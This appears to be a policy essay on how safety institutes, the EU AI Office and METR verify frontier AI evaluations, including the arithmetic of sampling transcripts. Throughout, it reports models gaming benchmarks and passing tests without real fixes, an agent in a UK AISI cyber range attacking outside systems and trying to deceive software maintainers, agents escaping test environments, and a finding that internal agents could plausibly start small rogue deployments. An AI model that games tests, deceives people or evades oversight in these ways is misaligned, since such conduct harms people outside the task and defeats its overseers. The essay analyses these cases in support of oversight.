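| SWE-bench Verified (498 coding tasks) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 coding tasks) | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 hacking tasks) | Produced the required effect without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

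The averages hide large differences between models. CAISI ran five models once on each of the 498 coding tasks, for a total of 2,490 attempts. A model passed the tests without a proper fix in five attempts, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which is 1% of that model's attempts. On CVE-Bench the problem was more in the tasks, since CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, but no guess was correct.

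A reviewer who drew 20 transcripts at random would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one successful cheat if the true rate were 4.8%, but only about a 4% chance if it were 0.2%. A random request of that size could easily have exposed the problem with CVE-Bench, but it would probably have missed o4-mini's shortcuts. CAISI found both because it had every transcript and could review them automatically.

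As a result, CAISI removed internet access from its coding evaluations, restricted it in its hacking evaluations to installing software packages and visiting approved websites, and rewrote several unclear rules. An old CVE-Bench prompt, for example, had banned agents from looking up any extra information, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and inspect the software they were attacking.

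### UK AISI's review of 122 runs

By July 2026, UK AISI had similar network controls in most of its evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for hacking exercises. That month it tested seven models on two ranges, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had acted against people and organisations outside the exercise, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

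AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, so the figures imply that about 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's involved at least one such action. These percentages are not reliable as general rates of misconduct. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt does not explain all of the misconduct,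 since agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

UK AISI was right to review every run. A random draw of 20 from the 122 would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one of the ten runs, enough to show that something had gone wrong. But it would have had only a 16% chance of including any particular run, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, even the transcripts leave it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

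The discovery began with a network alert. UK AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' behaviour during the evaluation, but is now building one. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, which means even an institute with complete records may not know what they contain.

### Who can check the institutes?

UK AISI published some of the prompts and a technical report on the incident. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not release prompts from their own recent incidents. UK AISI's disclosures allowed critics to argue about the design of the test. Some objected to the open internet access, and others thought it unsurprising that models hacked real systems when their goal could well involve doing so. Neither criticism depends on the full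 transcripts, but an outsider would need them to check whether there were really 19 actions or whether an eleventh run belonged on the list.

UK AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that the two were still discussing its scope. No such review appears to have come out by late 2026. The review would set a valuable precedent if METR could choose which transcripts to read, including some from the 112 runs that UK AISI had cleared.

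Institutes can also check each other. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on a version of OpenAI's o1 model that they had tested before its release. (US AISI was the earlier name of CAISI.) Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. If two teams reach similar conclusions from separate tests, a bug in one team's software is a less likely explanation. But both teams depended on OpenAI for access to the model, and running separate tests does not replace reading each other's transcripts.

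A wider international network of institutes, formed in November 2024, has also run joint exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The results were unusually easy to check because any group with enough computing power could repeat the tests on the same model. Repeating tests on an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement.

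Government institutes also face the dangers of publishing hacking transcripts and test questions, and developers that give access voluntarily can withdraw it if an institute reveals their secrets. These are good reasons to limit who reads the transcripts, but they don't justify withholding the results. América TeVé reports that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same objection applies to a government test that no outsider can examine.

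CAISI has recommended a compromise in which evaluators share data from a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest secret. If they can't share any transcripts, they can still publish their settings and explain how they looked for cheating. UK AISI and CAISI could also read random samples of each other's transcripts in confidence. Both use Inspect, so they could easily read each other's files. They would probably need the developers' consent, and the White House might also object if the reports from September are accurate.

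## The European Code of Practice and its rule on random samples

Several large developers have given the EU AI Office a written promise, which UK AISI and CAISI lack, to hand over samples from their own evaluations. The promise is part of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers that break the Act.

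### What Measure 7.3(1)(f) requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rule in Measure 7.3(1)(f) of the chapter on safety and security. It concerns the Model Report, in which a developer explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's "systemic risks" acceptable. These are risks of large-scale harm, and the developer must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer has to provide:

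1. at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
2. any particular transcripts that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk";
3. "a sufficiently large number" of random samples from a relevant evaluation, if the AI Office later asks for them.

The five samples are meant to help the AI Office interpret the results for itself. They can be single answers or "trajectories", the Code's word for transcripts, so in a test of an agent the AI Office should be able to follow what the agent did. But the measure mentions neither the score of each sample nor the model's written reasoning. Without the score, a reader can't tell whether a grader rejected a correct answer. The word "relevant" is also open to dispute. A developer clearly must provide samples from a test of bioweapons knowledge, but it might claim that a general coding benchmark isn't relevant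 to any systemic risk.

The duty to provide transcripts that matter to a risk covers cases that a small random sample would probably miss, such as a single run in which a model hid evidence. However, the developer judges which transcripts matter, and it can only do so if it has read them. CAISI, for example, did not know how much cheating its old logs contained until it searched them.

If the AI Office asks for more samples, the measure doesn't specify how many are sufficient or how soon they must arrive. It also lets the Office request only random samples. An official who noticed a suspiciously short successful attempt could not use the measure to demand its transcript unless the developer agreed that it mattered to a risk.

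The developer must normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it releases the model in the EU, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. But if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late. The developer must then send an interim report by the release date, which must give its reasons for releasing the model but need not include the samples. So the AI Office may not see any samples until three weeks after release.

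The AI Office can get more samples later only if the developer still has the logs. The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after release, and to keep information about serious incidents for at least five. Neither provision clearly covers the transcripts of ordinary evaluations. A developer that has promised further samples on request presumably has to keep them for some time, but Measure 7.3 doesn't specify how long.

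### Who has to follow the rule

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust it.

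The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. A company in Meta's position must still comply with Article 55, but it can demonstrate compliance in another way and has not committed to providing five samples.

It is less clear how much legal protection a company gets by signing. CSET writes that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code. But by the Code's own terms, it is only a guide to demonstrating compliance, and following it is not conclusive evidence. The AI Office could therefore accept five samples from each evaluation as all that the Code initially requires and still find the evaluations inadequate under the Act.

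Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What five samples can show

Suppose a share f of an evaluation's samples contains some fault, such as cheating. The chance that m random samples are all free of the fault is (1 − f)^m, so the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − (1 − f)^m. If f is 5% and m is 5, this is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

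By the same formula, a 95% chance of seeing the fault requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) samples, rounded up.

| Share of samples with the fault | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,497 |

Five random samples would have been useful in some real cases. In UK AISI's study of hacking exercises, one model never engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so five random transcripts from that model would have had at least an 83% chance of including such an attempt. CAISI found successful cheating in 4.8% of attempts on CVE-Bench, and five random transcripts would have had only about a 22% chance of including an example. If all five samples are clean, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about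 45%.

Five samples are also too few to check a score. If a developer reported a 60% pass rate when only 40% of attempts had passed, five random samples would include three or more passes about 32% of the time.

The rule is better at revealing faults that affect many evaluations, because the developer must provide at least five samples from each. If a Model Report covers 20 relevant evaluations, the AI Office receives at least 100 samples. A faulty setting that spoiled 5% of the attempts in every evaluation would have a 99% chance of appearing in at least one sample.

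The formula assumes a very large number of samples. If there are only 200 and ten of them contain the fault, as in the invented example of the 60% score, a reviewer needs 51 samples instead of 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If an evaluation has fewer than 299 samples, a reviewer worried about a fault that affects only 1% of them might as well ask for most or all of them.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, f is halved, and the chance of finding a fault present in 5% of samples by reading five drops to about 12%. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance rises from 59 to 119. Some faults are almost invisible in a single transcript. A reader of one τ-Bench transcript would have had little reason to suspect that the agent's worked examples came from the test, so the reviewer needs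 the agent's code as well as more samples.

The AI Office could use this arithmetic to decide what "a sufficiently large number" means. A request for 59 samples seems reasonable for an evaluation that a developer relies on to call a serious risk acceptable, and 299 would make sense where even rare misconduct matters, as in tests of whether a model evades human control. Requesting 59 samples from each of 20 evaluations would mean reading 1,180 transcripts, some of which may run to hundreds of messages. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, before the enforcement powers took effect, that only 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety, while the drafting chairs had recommended 100. The AI Office would probably have to use AI models for the first reading, as CAISI did.

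### The developer draws the samples

Measure 7.3 calls for random samples but doesn't specify who draws them or how, so in practice the developer can do it. If 5% of the samples involve cheating, a random set of five has a 77% chance of containing none, so a developer that kept drawing until it got a clean set would need only 1.3 draws on average. Even if 30% of the samples were faulty, it would need about six. The AI Office would have no way to know about the discarded draws. Protocols such as NoCherry can prove that nobody steered the selection, but the rule doesn't require one.

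The rule also doesn't require the developer to prove that the population of samples is complete. The Code requires "all results" of the evaluations relevant to a systemic risk, so a developer that reported only the best of several runs would break its promise. But Measure 7.3 doesn't require a count of the runs started, a list of samples or an explanation of which crashed runs the developer removed.

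According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also complain in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They say the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

### The powers behind the Code

The AI Office can get around some of these gaps by using Article 91 of the AI Act, which allows the Commission to demand documents and any further information it needs to establish whether a developer complies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The maximum is €15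 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

The AI Office could use Article 91 to demand a numbered list of every run and sample in an important evaluation, including the discarded ones. It could then choose numbers at random, add any entries that looked odd, and require those transcripts. The developer would have no say in the selection. The developer could still leave runs off the list, but a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for lying. The AI Office would have to show that it needed the samples to assess compliance, which should be easy if the developer had used the evaluation to justify a release.

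Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can do this when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own staff. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work, after considering whether they have had contracts with the developer or a competitor in at least the previous 12 months.

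The Commission may order the developer to switch off any logging that would track these tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed this provision in its comments on the draft because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour. With logging off, the Commission may hold the only transcripts, and the developer has to trust results it can't check, as outsiders usually must. If the Commission proposes a fine, the regulation lets the developer appoint outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read unredacted documents in the Commission's file. They may not share the contents with anyone who hasn't signed the same terms. A similar arrangement could let independent experts read evaluation samples that are too sensitive to publish.

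The AI Office can't freely publish the samples it receives. According to the Code, Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential information, covers everything developers send under the safety chapter. This gives developers less reason to withhold raw transcripts, but the public has to rely on the AI Office's judgement. Signatories are only required to publish a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit for greatly reducing public scrutiny.

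### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the EU was in much the same position as Britain. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission used Article 91 within a month of gaining its new powers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq, which dates the requests to 29 August, describes two sets, one on safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other on copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the recipients,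 and a request for information does not mean it has found a breach.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that every company had replied by early November. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A request for random samples would do little to find incidents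 that nobody has recorded.

None of these accounts mentions a formal investigation or a demand for individual samples. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself.

The AI Act may not cover every test. Legal experts disagree about whether it applies to the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no powers over an agent in a pre-release test. The argument is weaker if the developer later releases the tested model in the EU, because the Model Report must cover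 the evaluations behind that release.

### What outside evaluators get under Appendix 3.5

Measure 7.3 entitles only the AI Office to samples. Appendix 3.5 of the Code, however, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of evaluating models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

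The developer must give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, this can include the model's written reasoning, a version with the fewest safeguards and the results of past evaluations. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse inputs and outputs from the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. But "past model evaluation results" could mean only a table of scores, and the developer has to supply these only "as appropriate". Evaluators also have no right equivalent to the AI Office's to read five random transcripts behind a score.

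A developer does not have to use outside evaluators in two situations. One is when it has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but has failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

A developer is also exempt from outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that could make the new model materially more dangerous. A more capable model might wrongly qualify if its scores were too low because it refused many tasks or a faulty grader marked it down. The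 developer must justify the exemption to the AI Office in the Model Report, and the samples behind the benchmark scores would be among the best for the Office to request.

Industry objected to broader access while the Code was still in draft. The second draft asked developers to give external evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access to models and sufficient time, engineering support and computing budgets. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that this went far beyond existing practice, where companies give access to selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It recommended accepting alternatives after release, such as external research and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults.

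The drafters conceded part of this in the final text. They asked for "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive" access, told developers to consider security risks and required evaluators to protect confidential information. They kept the provisions on time, computing budgets and engineering support, and did not accept bug bounties as a substitute for outside evaluation before release. In their statement, the chairs said only that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" after feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts.

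The compromise leaves evaluators with a standard they may struggle to enforce. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They say evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous.

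The industry paper's objections are much weaker against a right to samples. Reading 59 transcripts requires no access to the model's weights, almost no computing power and little help from the developer's engineers. The transcripts may contain dangerous instructions or secret test questions, but Appendix 3.5 already requires evaluators to maintain information security and keep commercial secrets. A developer that trusts an evaluator with a version of the model with few safeguards has little reason to refuse it a random sample of transcripts.

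## METR's reviews of company risk reports

The Code of Practice leaves outside evaluators to negotiate with each company over which records they may read. METR has described its negotiations with Anthropic in unusual detail. In its risk reports, Anthropic uses test results and other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR reviews the argument. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, each of a report by Anthropic.

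### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, was unreliable on long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide its reasoning on them.

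Anthropic published most of its evidence, including capability scores and observations of released models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private material METR received, including the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also received "unredacted sample data" from the alignment tests in the model's system card, which look for harmful intentions and behaviour. METR doesn't specify how many samples it received, whether they were full transcripts or who selected them. Anthropic supplied them from existing files, so it probably selected them.

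METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. To test the answers, it got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

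In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to conceal its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR only had to ask to get this correction, but the correction also depended on Anthropic investigating thoroughly and reporting an unwelcome answer.

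METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. These estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability since Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic redacted them, along with details of how it trains models and filters training data, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information about the jump in ability, because METR's conclusions relied on it. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate, and METR agreed that the estimate itself should stay secret.

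### Opus 4.6: answers instead of transcripts

Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This time METR asked about more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR also read another internal critique and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's list of the evidence Anthropic shared includes no transcripts.

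METR accepted written answers to some questions that transcripts could have answered better. Anthropic had given the model impossible tasks to see whether it would cheat. METR objected that Anthropic could have used the transcripts to check whether the model reasons openly about its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR dropped the objection. The reply may well be right, but "generally" could mean 60% of the cheating runs or 99%. If METR had read 20 random transcripts of cheating and found open reasoning in all of them, it could have concluded with 95% confidence that the true share was at least 86%.

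In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that Anthropic's experiments with SHADE-Arena had methodological problems. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Leaving out this kind of information didn't count as a redaction, because it had never been in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it.

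METR disagreed most with Anthropic's alignment tests, many of which place the model in simulated scenarios. METR expected the model to recognise that these scenarios were artificial, which would make good behaviour in them weak evidence. It also knew of misbehaviour outside these tests, partly from its own transcripts. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, although it had used different software and detection procedures for the two models. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, and was more confident of this because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

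Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant and six minor objections from its review. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and recommends the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the later version, readers would have had little idea what the outside review changed.

### A survey of 16 employees

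Anthropic also argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

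For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and another internal review. Five survey respondents at first chose an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR received only Anthropic's summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it couldn't check.

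In its March review, METR had written that all five employees changed their answers after the follow-up. Anthropic now disclosed that one of them had never directly given the new answer. Anthropic had counted that employee among those who thought the model fell short because the person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The error concerned only one employee, but METR had repeated it in its own review, and reading the five original conversations would have revealed it.

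The survey's design was a bigger problem. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 1% would have produced the same result as 16 who each put it at 45%. The title and introduction also told employees that the survey would help rule a danger level in or out, which METR thought might have nudged them towards ruling it out.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. As in March, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review, and it promised another if Anthropic made further changes that affected METR's opinions.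 Neither version covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed when the reviews came out on 8 May.

### Two levels of access in autumn 2026

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (behaviour that goes against what people intend) from "very low" to "low". The new rating covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

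Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but Anthropic had chosen all the evidence, including any transcript excerpts. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced greater access for independent evaluators, and they expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

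Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access. The review draws on the private report and "extensive other non-public data". It is unclear from this description whether the data included statistics, transcripts or both, or who selected them. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learned this on 5 November, almost four months later.

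### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had meanwhile carried out its own assessment, published in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. They also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

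METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR tested the models itself, so it could read any complete transcript it chose from those tests. To learn about the agents' everyday work inside the companies, it relied heavily on information from the companies, along with published research and the findings of an employee who had worked inside Anthropic.

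METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had what they needed to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments very hard to shut down. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Because the assessment covers whatever a company is using internally at the time, METR does not have to wait for a model's release.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report, and METR wrote that report. None of the four companies had a right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

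A company could leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, apparently even after reading METR's private report about it. These four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, a report on the industry will make it look better than it is.

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It needs good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the risk. A reader commented below METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is hard to dispute while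 the evaluations are voluntary.

### Control over publication

Anthropic had more control over METR's text in the October 2026 review than any company had over the Frontier Risk Report five months earlier, so the companies' rights did not shrink steadily.

| Publication | Company's rights | Effect, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that it concerned confidentiality | No modifications by Anthropic |
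| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | One minor objection reworded to reveal less |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Silent withdrawal and control over its own private information, but no veto over the report | Some supporting details removed without individual notices |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
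| Automated research review, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Important redactions described in the review |

A veto can do more damage than a redaction because readers may never learn that a review existed. In the two reviews of spring 2026, Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports. Readers could then have noticed if a vetoed review never appeared.

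For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers of that report have to accept METR's judgment of what was relevant, though they might have weighed the evidence differently.

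### Reviewing a company's case or building another

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR marked the "adequacy of information" as sufficient for every claim it rated on that measure. By METR's definition, this means that Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and left no important ambiguity that it could easily have cleared up. The rating does not require METR to have checked the evidence against the original records.

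Reviewing a company's own argument still has advantages. The company knows far more about its models than any outsider and has to commit to claims that others can test. The work can also require few resources, as the October review shows. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of the training pressure and its description of the survey, and an evaluator working only from its own tests would probably have missed both errors.

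The main disadvantage of these reviews is that the company chooses the question. In its February report, Anthropic treated the lack of full automation as enough reason to consider the risk low. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction. METR could point out this gap in its review, but it needed a separate investigation to fill it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, summarises the results, which METR published in November. Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

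The choice of question also affected what METR could tell readers about rogue deployments. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that a persistent rogue deployment of Opus 4.6 inside the company contributed little to the expected risk of catastrophe. In May, METR asked its own question about the most capable internal models and reported that small rogue deployments were plausible. The two findings are compatible, since a small deployment need not lead to a catastrophe and the models may have differed. But a company can learn much more from the second finding about what to guard against.

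However, an independent assessment may be harder for readers to check than a review of a published argument, where they can at least compare the criticism with the original. METR acknowledged that some of the findings that most informed its November conclusions had been redacted. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

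Neither approach works well if the company doesn't know what its own records contain. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to document incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, so that its claims to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious.

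## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could look for evidence instead of waiting to be sent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

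Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about it and speak directly to employees, which lets them verify whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

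### METR's proposals and Anthropic's terms

The negotiations were difficult. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings said in a Reuters story carried by CNA that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

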